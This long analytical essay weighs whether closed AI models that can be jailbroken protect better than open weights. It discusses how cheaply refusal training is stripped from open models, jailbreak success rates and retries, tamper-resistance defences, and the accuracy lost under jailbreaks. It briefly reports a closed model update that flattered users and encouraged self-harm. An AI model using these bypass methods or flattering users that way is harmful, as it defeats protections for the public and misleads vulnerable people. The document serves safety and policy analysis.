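# Whether closed AI models that can be jailbroken protect better than open weights

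## The argument that closed safeguards add little, and how to test it

A large language model is, for most practical purposes, its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, have open weights, meaning the company publishes these numbers and anyone can download the model, run it on their own or rented computers, and alter it. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, so the company keeps the weights and users reach the models only through a service it controls, such as a chat application or a programming interface (API).

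Both closed and open models vary in how much access they give. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, list seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are all free to copy. The four most restricted levels usually count as closed, though one of them lets customers retrain the model to some extent through the provider's service. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws the critical line where the weights become public, as do most writers, because that step is irreversible. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open weights come with "no undo button". Even if a hosting website deletes its copy, nobody can delete the copies that people have already made.

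A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. The other safeguards operate outside the model. Classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models, screen inputs and outputs and can block a response. Staff and software monitor accounts and ban some of them. When the provider learns of a weakness, it can patch the service for every user at once. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the refusal training, and can retrain the model until it no longer refuses, which is called safeguard removal here. A developer may publish filters alongside the weights, but the person running the model can leave them off.

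Safeguards also produce false positives, blocking harmless requests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case from 2026. After AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models. The models' guardrails wrongly flagged the company's reverse engineering as an attack, so it used open-weight models instead.

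A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks are one-off and work for a single request or a narrow set. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. Companies and governments look for both through red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses.

### The argument and its proponents

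Red-teamers keep succeeding, and some people conclude from this that private weights protect little more than public ones. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Attackers can jailbreak every closed model.
2. Jailbreaks are cheap.
3. A jailbroken closed model helps an attacker as much as an unguarded open one.
4. So keeping the weights private adds little protection.

Published versions of the argument tend to assert one or two of these steps and leave the rest unstated. The bluntest is *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, a 2023 essay by the academics Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar. They use "model alignment" to mean training that changes the model itself, chiefly to make it refuse harmful requests, and they call it "pointless against adversaries who can write code or have even a small budget". A government can train its own model, and a scammer or a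 terrorist group can pay someone to remove the refusals from an open one. Research at the time suggested that customers could also remove them from closed models through the retraining services that some providers sell.

The essay supports less than people might take from it, though, because it mainly argues against relying on refusal training. Its only point about closure itself is the one about retraining services, and it leaves input and output filters outside its scope. It also grants that alignment "raises the bar" and praises the defences that a provider can build around a product, such as scanning for known attack strings, because none of them needs to be bulletproof. *AI safety is not a model property*, on the same website, likewise denies that aligning models is useless and calls for defences that reach well beyond the model.

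*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024) makes a more careful version of the argument. It leaves open whether closed releases are safer, but warns against assuming that they intrinsically are, and asks analysts to examine how good the closed safeguards are, since the protections on existing APIs are fallible. Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI, went further. According to The Decoder, some time after the release of Llama 2 he called a study of open models "nails in the coffin" of the idea that they are more dangerous than closed ones. NVIDIA's industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, made the argument again in July 2026, noting that outsiders can breach and misuse closed models too.

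Some people in computer security make a similar argument against guarding weights from theft. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes the common objection that bad actors do not need the weights because they will choose easier ways to abuse a model. In response, the paper cites an experiment by Zou and colleagues, who used two small open models to develop strings of text that defeat refusal training. The strings also worked strikingly well on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude. If that holds generally, closed models are easy to jailbreak partly because open weights are available, so the ease of jailbreaking them is poor evidence that publishing weights changes nothing.

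The first step of the argument is practically true, since government testers have found a way past every system they have examined, but it leaves open how long the next attacker will need. Defenders of closed safeguards answer the second step by pointing out that an easy jailbreak often yields a single answer, whereas a serious project needs many answers from a provider that may close the account at any time. The third step fails when the jailbreak makes the answers worse or lets only some of them through. The conclusion follows only if misuse is about as hard with the weights as without them, and a list of successful jailbreaks is not enough to show that.

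Claims that jailbreaking is easy need to state how much time it takes. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a security company, considers jailbreaking now common and relatively easy. Mindgard's example was the open-weight model Kimi 2.6. The company called the work simple, but it took a week to get from the first jailbreak to the least restrained version of the model. That is little time for a criminal group with a year-long plan, but a lot for a teenager with a grudge or anyone who had to repeat the work every month.

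### The same model, offered in two ways

An attacker who jailbreaks a closed model instead of using an open model with its safeguards removed may simply want the more capable model, so this choice doesn't show that the closed model's safeguards hardly matter. Closed models have usually been ahead, and Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best ones led by less than a year in early 2026. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that bad actors have both a weaker open model with no safeguards and a stronger closed model with many. This is realistic, but comparing the two models mixes the effect of access with the effect of capability.

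The cleaner test compares two releases of the same model. In one, the developer offers it only through a guarded service, and in the other, the developer posts the weights for download. Any difference in what attackers can then do comes from the form of access. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, a defence of open models, addresses this comparison when it rejects the belief that they pose a greater risk than "equally powerful closed models". The test should also specify whether the guarded service lets customers retrain the model, because retraining gives attackers a second way to bypass the safeguards, and a result for a chat application may not apply to such a service.

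Supporters of open weights often add a separate argument, that bad people will get open models whatever any one company does. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports the slogan for it, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI." Because this argument is about the availability of substitutes, it would be just as strong if closed safeguards were unbreakable, so evidence about jailbreaks can't support or weaken it.

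### Marginal risk

The two releases differ by the marginal risk of publishing the weights, which is the harm that publication adds beyond what people could already do without it. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found high-level consensus that openness should be judged by its marginal risk relative to closed models and other technologies. Some people will jailbreak a closed model and do damage with it, and that damage belongs to the baseline. The claim that closed safeguards add little means that the baseline already contains nearly all the harm that publication would bring, so the marginal risk is close to zero.

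Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step procedure. The analyst names the threat and the attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against it and found six incomplete. Those six did not provide enough evidence to show that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make their findings wrong.

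They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because a closed provider can monitor its users but may not be able to tell attackers from defenders, since both make the same requests. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because providers of closed image models can enforce guardrails, users of open ones easily bypass them, and the harm was already happening. So how much protection closed models give may depend on the type of misuse, even when every model involved can be jailbroken. The judgment on software flaws is also dated. It was made in early 2024, and by August 2026 Astral Codex Ten was describing AI systems as very good at hacking, perhaps superhuman.

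The choice of baseline can determine how much risk an open release appears to add. Almost any new release adds only a little compared with the open models already in circulation. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases, each acceptable when compared with the one before, can add up to a large increase in total risk. If the baseline is instead the same model behind a guarded service, the added risk depends on how much the safeguards hinder people, which has to be measured.

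### What a misuse project costs

Let a misuse project be one complete attempt at something harmful, such as a fraud campaign or an intrusion into a company's network. Its cost to the attacker, as far as the model is concerned, is

cost per misuse project = S/N + u

S is the search cost, which is what the attacker spends to get a working bypass of the safeguards, including the monetary value of time and skill. N is the bypass's lifetime, measured by the number of projects it serves before the provider patches it or the attacker loses the accounts. The running cost u is what one project costs once the bypass works, including retries and replacement accounts. S/N is the search cost per project.

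The same formula applies to open weights, where S is the cost of removing the safeguards and u is mostly the cost of computing. No provider can limit N by cutting off access, so an attacker with many projects can spread S across all of them. As N grows, S/N approaches zero and the cost per project approaches u.

Here are some invented round numbers for a single model.

| Form of access | S | N | u | S/N + u |
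|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, safeguards removed | $500 | 100 | $5 | $10 |
| Guarded service, bypass hard to find and soon patched | $18,000 | 2 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Guarded service, same bypass, patched late | $18,000 | 100 | $1,000 | $1,180 |
| Guarded service, bypass easy to find | $100 | 2 | $5 | $55 |

An attacker can break the model in every row, but a project costs a thousand times as much in the second row as in the first, and only five and a half times as much in the last. Sceptics about closed safeguards believe that real services resemble the last row, while defenders believe that they resemble the second. The third row shows how much of the protection can depend on patching alone. The bypass is as hard to find as in the second row, but each project costs about an eighth as much because one search serves a hundred projects. Posting a jailbreak online also lowers the cost,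 because it brings S close to zero for everyone who reads it. However, the provider can read it too, and N is then likely to fall.

Cost has to be adjusted for a fourth quantity, retained usefulness (q), which is the share of the unguarded model's usefulness that the attacker still gets. If the jailbreak in the second row halves the quality of the help, q is 0.5, and a full project's worth of help costs roughly $20,000 instead of $10,000. This adjustment is rough because an attacker who gets nine of ten steps but not the essential one may have gained nothing useful. Removing the safeguards from open weights can also damage a model, so q needs to be measured for both open and closed models.

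In this notation, saying that a model "can be broken" means that S is finite. It gives no size for S and no information about N, u or q. People have nevertheless treated it as decisive. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to disable both for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood that the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported the company's objection that it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". If Anthropic's description was right, S was finite for a few requests and unknown for the rest.

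Whether a difference in cost prevents any harm depends on who the attackers are. With the figures in the first two rows, closing the model does not stop a state agency that would pay $10,000 a project, or one that trains its own models, as Narayanan and colleagues observe. It also makes no difference to someone who would not spend even $10. It stops only attackers for whom the project is worth between $10 and $10,000, so if there are none, the thousandfold difference in cost prevents no harm. Attackers may also be deterred by the risk that the developer of a closed service will identify them, which they avoid by running downloaded weights at home.

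## What it takes to strip the safeguards from open weights

Anyone running downloaded weights can trivially leave off the external filters, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Refusal training is harder to undo because it is in the weights themselves.

Stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far less work than building one. A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase in which developers train it on trillions of words and word fragments. Refusal training comes later and changes how the model responds to certain requests, while leaving most of that knowledge in place. An attacker therefore only has to change the model's responses, not teach it chemistry or programming. One way is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples.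 Another is editing the weights directly to suppress the internal activity that accompanies a refusal. Fine-tuning a model on harmless material for an ordinary business purpose can also weaken its refusals unintentionally.

### What removal costs

The computing time needed to remove a model's safeguards fell quickly. *Badllama 3* (2024) estimates that, for a model about as good as the smaller version of Meta's Llama 3, removal took hundreds of GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI processor) in 2022, tens in 2023 and a few minutes in 2024. These figures are rough, because the one for 2022 scales up another team's training run on a smaller model and the one for 2023 comes from private communication. Part of the fall came from models shrinking, since the 2022 figure is for a model with 65 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and the 2024 figure is for one with 8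 billion. Pretraining the larger model took more than 100 GPU-years, so removing its safeguards took less than a thousandth as much computing time.

There is less evidence on the strongest open models. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, a secondary account, describes an April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, which it calls the strongest open-weight language model at the time. The researchers spent less than $500 on computing for their fine-tuning experiment, not counting their own time. This happens to match the search cost for open weights in the earlier table, which was invented.

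Until recently, skill was probably a bigger obstacle than money. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of altered models and the people who make them, removing safeguards required a working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025, when a free program reduced the job to a single command. People published about 89 newly stripped models a month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before the program's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of people or groups who had made at least one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

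In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether safeguards can be removed without ruining the model. They used 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences against tampering. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with 40 attempts to find good settings for each kind. They then kept the most harmful result among those where the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, had dropped by no more than a tenth. Their harm score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complies with dangerous requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it, and the undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

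When the researchers dropped the limit on lost ability and maximised only the harm score, one retraining method cut the MMLU-Pro score of Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 59% to 18%. A careless attacker can end up with a model that complies with every request but answers few questions correctly. Attackers have to search for settings that avoid this, although each attempt on a small model takes little compute.

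Larger models were no harder to strip. In a shorter trial, the same kind of fine-tuning with 64 examples brought the harm score to 0.93 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 0.83 for the 8-billion version. An attacker also gains more from stripping a large model. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimated dangerous ability by multiplying a model's accuracy on weapons-related questions by the share of dangerous requests it complied with. The gap in this estimate between the guarded and stripped versions widened with size in both model families tested, which makes sense if larger models know more and refusals had been hiding that knowledge. The weapons-related questions were multiple-choice and mostly harmless in themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how much a stripped model could help someone carry out a real project.

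### Most users download a copy that someone else altered

People who want a model without safeguards rarely have to remove the safeguards themselves. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to an AI developer. They warn against assessing any of these groups alone, because a professional team can strip a model and post the result for ordinary users to download. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

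10a Labs found 12,360 repositories (pages that host files) connected with safeguard removal on Hugging Face, dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 held original altered models and 8,164 held compressed copies, which need less memory and so run on cheaper machines. The rest held datasets or blends of several models. The people who strip models are mostly not the people who repackage them. Only 24% of those who stripped models also redistributed models, and 61% published just one stripped model. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with 52% of the compressed copies coming from three accounts.

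These numbers depend on the method. 10a Labs had an AI model sort the repositories and did not check its accuracy against human judgments. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, used a different method and counted 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on safeguards for open models, Casper said a simple search finds about 7,000. All three counts are in the thousands, so these models aren't scarce.

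Download counts are a better measure of how widely people use the copies. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives an average of 15,461 downloads per altered model, or about 179 million in all. A few very popular models raise that average. The tenth most downloaded had about 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten made up at least a seventh of the total, and most models must have had far fewer than the average. One person or automated system can also download a model many times, and many users have no criminal purpose. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that use or recommend altered models. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest, which include many general-purpose chatbots, as ambiguous.

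A copy advertised as free of safeguards may still refuse some requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average. People who download a poor copy can try another, so they mainly lose the time it takes to find a good one.

Taking down the original does little to stop copies from spreading. After 10a Labs collected its data, a prolific redistributor's account and its 936 compressed models disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies persist elsewhere. A few accounts do most of the repackaging, so Hugging Face could probably slow the supply of new copies by acting against them.

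### Running the largest models

An attacker who downloads an altered copy doesn't have to remove the safeguards but still has to run the model. This is easy for small models. In the 10a Labs collection, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that can run on laptops and consumer graphics cards.

The largest open models are far harder to run. According to the news site Forkast, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a download of about 1.56 terabytes. Dombrowski and colleagues' software can strip the safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one server with eight H100 processors, a common data-centre chip. That server has 640 gigabytes of graphics memory, so Kimi K3 would need three of them just to hold its weights. At $3 an hour per processor, renting three servers would cost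 about $1,700 a day. The download is already down to about four and a half bits per parameter, so there is less room to compress it further, as people do to run smaller models on laptops. Fine-tuning a model this size takes even more memory and requires people who know how to spread the work across several machines.

Tse and colleagues conclude that for the largest open models, the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. That seems right for anyone who wants to run such a model privately, but it is less certain if someone with the hardware strips the model's safeguards and rents out access, as already happens with smaller models. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that sells access to an altered model of 24 billion parameters for $0.20 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Customers of such a service need no hardware or expertise. The provider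 could keep records and close accounts, but customers can take the same weights to another host or run them at home.

Hardware also becomes less of a barrier over time for any given level of ability. *Badllama 3* treats an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 as roughly equal to an older one eight times its size. If this continues, a model as capable as today's data-centre models will run on much cheaper equipment, although the leading models will also have improved by then.

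### Attempts to make removal harder

Developers who publish weights can rely only on protections built into the weights before release. Some try tamper-resistant training, which aims to make refusals survive later changes to the model. In one version, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model so that those attacks work less well. Other versions disrupt the internal activity that would lead to a harmful answer.

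Researchers often measure a safeguard's resistance by how many steps of adversarial fine-tuning it withstands, where each step updates the weights once using a small batch of examples. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps. But Casper and colleagues found that the best defences last only several hundred steps when outside teams test them, and that ordinary safety training fails within dozens.

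Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models of 8 billion parameters. None held up against the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. Four barely changed the average harm score on the two chat models. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, about what guessing would achieve, and attackers could still push the average harm score to 0.70 or higher. TAR, which simulates attacks during training, lowered the worst harm score by 0.12 in a published model, but that model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

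Some defences worked against a deliberately weakened attack, limited to 64 training steps and to data in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. With its settings tuned for this attack, one defence cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the tuned defences all ended with scores of 0.82 or higher. Anyone who holds the weights can choose the number of steps and the data, so defences that only stop the weak attack offer little protection for an open release. They may be more useful to a closed provider that sells fine-tuning and can limit what its customers do.

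Filtering the training data has worked better. If a model never learns the dangerous material, removing its refusals exposes much less. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats before pretraining. Casper, who worked on that paper, said in his talk that filtering improved resistance to tampering about tenfold over earlier methods applied after pretraining. Casper and colleagues' survey reports that the filtered models withstood thousands of steps and that filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The filter also removed many harmless documents. Since the survey shares authors with the experiment, a test by an unconnected team would be more convincing, especially because defences have fared poorly when outsiders attacked them.

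Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps could take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the missing material and telling good information from bad might be harder, but they say it's unclear how far this would hold attackers back. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when its input included a text containing the answer. So filtering probably hinders novices, who don't know what to look up, more than experts. It's also unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

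OpenAI had less success with a milder measure, cutting several biology-related datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained without these cuts. After they trained both to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the material on a subject still leaves a great deal to learn from.

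### Testing the stripped model before release

If refusals are this easy to remove, a developer can't judge how dangerous a model is to publish by testing how well it refuses. Before the release of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore assumed that attackers would get past the refusals, and measured what the model could do afterwards. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could retrain an existing model but not build one of that quality from scratch. They also used OpenAI's own training methods, which most attackers would not have.

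Extra training that rewarded compliance brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0%, while the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Further training covered biology, with access to a web browser, and, separately, hacking. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model did better than human experts. The retrained model fell well short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of the four in-house biology tests and trailed it on the rest.

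OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI then published the weights. It justified the release by the model's limited capabilities and did not rely on refusals to stop a determined attacker. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not have published a model that reached High once its safeguards were removed, however well it refused before then. The company was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology.

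OpenAI's results should be read with some caution because the company was testing its own model before a release it wanted to make. However, the team didn't retrain the rival open models, so it underestimated what attackers could get from them and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, an error that would weaken the case for release. In a 2026 survey, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

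Developers can also release a model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3, then opened it to more users through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives a developer more chances to find a problem while it can still withhold the weights.

### The cost formula for open weights

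The evidence is good enough to replace the invented figures for open weights with rough ranges. The daily cost for the largest models is the Kimi K3 estimate above, which assumes a rental price.

| Attacker | Search cost (S) | Running cost (u) | Retained usefulness (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strips a model of up to about 70 billion parameters | Probably tens to hundreds of dollars, and less skill than before | Own hardware or modest rental | About 0.9 or more on general tests, if done well |
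| Downloads an altered copy | Time to find a good one | Own hardware, or cents per million tokens from a host | Varies, since many copies still refuse some requests |
| Strips one of the largest models and runs it privately | Under $500 of computing in one reported case, plus specialist time | Over $1,000 a day | Little public measurement |

The values for q are the weakest part of the table. The 0.9 is a cutoff that Hossain and colleagues chose when they rejected any result that lost more than a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score. Nobody in these studies carried out a complete misuse project with both the original and the stripped model to see how much less the stripped one helped.

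The table has no column for the lifetime N because the provider sets no limit on it in any of the three cases. In April 2025 OpenAI could return its closed model GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could publish a safer version, but nobody would have to install it, and an attacker with a working copy would have good reason not to.

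An attacker can keep using the same stripped copy until they switch to a better model or the police arrest them.

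## One-off jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and the reliability misuse requires

Someone who jailbreaks a closed model may get an answer to only one question, whereas anyone with a copy of an open model whose safeguards have been removed can ask it whatever they like, as often as they like.

A harmful project usually takes many questions. Someone breaking into a company's network has to find a way in, gain wider privileges, move between machines, avoid detection and copy the data out. Their questions at each stage depend on what happened at the stage before, and much of the help they want is in working out why something failed, so they can't write all the questions in advance and check that a jailbreak works on each. With a one-off jailbreak, they have to look for another whenever it doesn't work on the next question, unless they can split the task into requests that look harmless.

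In the cost formula, a one-off jailbreak usually has a lifetime N of less than one project. Suppose, with invented prices, that a project needs ten kinds of help and the attacker has to find a separate $200 jailbreak for each. N is then 0.1, and the search cost per project is $2,000. If a universal jailbreak also costs $2,000 to find but serves 20 projects before the provider patches it, the search cost per project is $100.

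A one-off jailbreak can still lead to serious damage if the attacker lacks only one thing. For example, an experienced criminal group may be able to do everything an attack requires except find an unknown flaw in a widely used program, in which case a single answer identifying one would be enough.

### What counts as universal

Testers and companies agree that a universal jailbreak must work on many requests, but they don't agree on how many or which. In its June 2026 statement on Fable 5, Anthropic defined one as a method that can "very broadly bypass the model's safeguards" and unblock a wide range of hacking abilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, require the method to work consistently across a wide variety of harmful queries. Neither definition includes a number, but FAR.AI, the safety research organisation that Gleave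 leads, sets one in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five domains.

A hypothetical jailbreak that works on 80% of harmful requests in biology, 60% in chemistry and 30% in hacking would be universal under FAR.AI's rule. It would not be universal if the threshold were 75% in every domain, 75% on average, or 90% in at least one domain. Two honest testers with the same data could therefore disagree about whether they had found a universal jailbreak. The choice of rule would affect FAR.AI's own count, because the jailbreaks its random search found tended to pass the threshold in only one domain.

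A jailbreak's measured success rate also depends on the test questions. FAR.AI's *ClearHarm* is a set of questions about unambiguous harms, such as building chemical or biological weapons. FAR.AI found it harder to get harmful answers to these than to the questions in earlier sets, which include many that some developers' rules would allow a model to answer. A jailbreak could therefore score above 75% on an older set but below it on *ClearHarm*.

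Testers also have to decide which safeguards a jailbreak must beat. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* distinguishes talking a model out of a refusal from defeating a classifier. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous material.

Another measure is how many models a jailbreak works on. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring scheme from an AI bug-bounty programme, gives weight to the number of models and companies affected. A jailbreak that gets the same forbidden answer from ten companies' models scores highly on that measure but is still one-off in the sense used here.

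### Ten steps at 75%

Suppose an attacker needs the model's help with each of a project's ten steps, and a jailbreak succeeds on each step 75% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten succeed on the first attempt is 0.75^10, or about 6%.

Retries raise this a great deal. An attacker who makes up to three independent attempts at a step gets nowhere only if all three fail, which happens 0.25^3, or 1.6%, of the time. Each step then succeeds 98.4% of the time, and all ten succeed about 85% of the time. With a success rate p, up to k attempts per step and n steps, the formula is

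chance of completing the project = (1 − (1 − p)^k)^n

The table applies it to a ten-step project. The last column assumes that the attacker keeps retrying until every step has succeeded.

| Success rate per attempt (p) | One attempt per step | Up to three attempts per step | Average requests needed with unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 1 in 10 million | 0.08% | 50 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 26% | 20 |
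| 75% | 6% | 85% | 13 |
| 95% | 60% | 99.9% | 10.5 |

Even at a 20% success rate, an attacker with unlimited retries eventually succeeds, but about 40 of the 50 requests fail. Each failure adds to the running cost u and gives the provider another chance to notice the account. Someone running an open model at home with its safeguards removed can fail any number of times unseen. So a low success rate protects a closed model mainly if the provider limits retries or responds to them.

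### Repeated failures and unnoticed errors

The 85% figure assumes that each retry has a fresh 75% chance of success, which may not be true. A classifier might block a quarter of attempts more or less at random, or it might always block the same quarter of requests. A tester who tried each request once would measure a 75% success rate either way. But if the same requests always fail, retrying doesn't help, and an attacker whose ten steps are a random sample of requests would finish only about 6% of the time.

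Real systems probably fall between these extremes. If half the failures are permanent, 12.5% of requests never work, and up to three attempts per step give about a 26% chance of finishing all ten. Further retries barely raise that chance. An attacker can reword a blocked request or look for a second jailbreak, but either option means more searching.

Failures can also cluster by project, which helps the attacker. A jailbreak might work on every step of three-quarters of projects and on no step of the others. Its average is still 75%, but an attacker finishes 75% of projects without retrying. This could happen if a jailbreak works every time on some subjects and never on others, since the steps of one project often concern the same subject. Testers can't tell these cases apart from a success rate averaged over unrelated questions. They would have to repeat the same requests and run whole projects.

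Attackers also have to notice that they need to retry. A refusal is obvious, but a wrong answer may look like a right one. Suppose every failure in the 75% example is a plausible wrong answer. An expert who spots the errors and asks up to three times per step has an 85% chance of finishing. A novice who accepts the first answer to each question gets all ten right only 6% of the time. The novice could ask each question three times and go with the majority. At least two of three answers are right 84% of the time, so this raises the chance of getting all ten right to about 18%.

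An expert can also do some of the work without the model. One who can fill in any two missing steps needs the model to succeed on only eight of the ten, which happens 53% of the time without retries. So although a novice would gain more from a model that always worked, an expert gains much more from one that often fails.

The gap between them is probably smaller in hacking, because anyone can run code to see whether it works. In biology or chemistry, checking an answer may take weeks and require equipment, and a mistake may injure the person making it.

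### Whether jailbreaking makes the answers worse

It is hard to measure how often a jailbroken model gives wrong answers to dangerous questions, because judging a bomb design takes an expert and testers often have no unguarded version of the model for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions, 1,000 school maths problems and some harder competition maths. They instructed or trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models to refuse these subjects, then tried eight kinds of jailbreak.

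They also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small closed model, with its own safety training in place. They reworded maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which made the model refuse most of them. Because odd wording alone might cause mistakes, they compared these problems with versions about unicorns and magic potions.

Their "jailbreak tax" is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, counting only the questions it answers. It equals 1 − q for that test. On Llama the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and it could differ widely between jailbreaks that got past refusals equally often. The largest losses came from attacks in which another AI model rewrote the request. On Claude 3.5 Haiku the loss reached 26%. In one of the reworded problems, a jailbroken model gave a detailed explanation but answered 7 kilograms instead of 20, a mistake that a novice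 could easily accept.

Anyone with Llama's weights can fine-tune it to stop refusing, and doing so reduced its accuracy only slightly. Some prompt-only attacks preserved accuracy about as well. Users of a closed model therefore did not always get worse answers than someone with the weights, but they had to find one of the better attacks.

Newer models lose much less capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five of the company's Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards, and 19 of the 28 disguised the request in some kind of code. The researchers used harmless multiple-choice science questions, mostly on biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, to imitate an attacker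 who refines their prompts. A real attacker wouldn't have the answer key, so they couldn't pick the best prompt as reliably.

The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak and then the average across the 28 jailbreaks, for the weakest model and for the strongest model at its highest reasoning setting.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
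| WMDP Bio (knowledge related to biological weapons) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| VCT (virology, text questions only) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning problems) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |
| Average share of accuracy lost | 33.1% | 7.7% |

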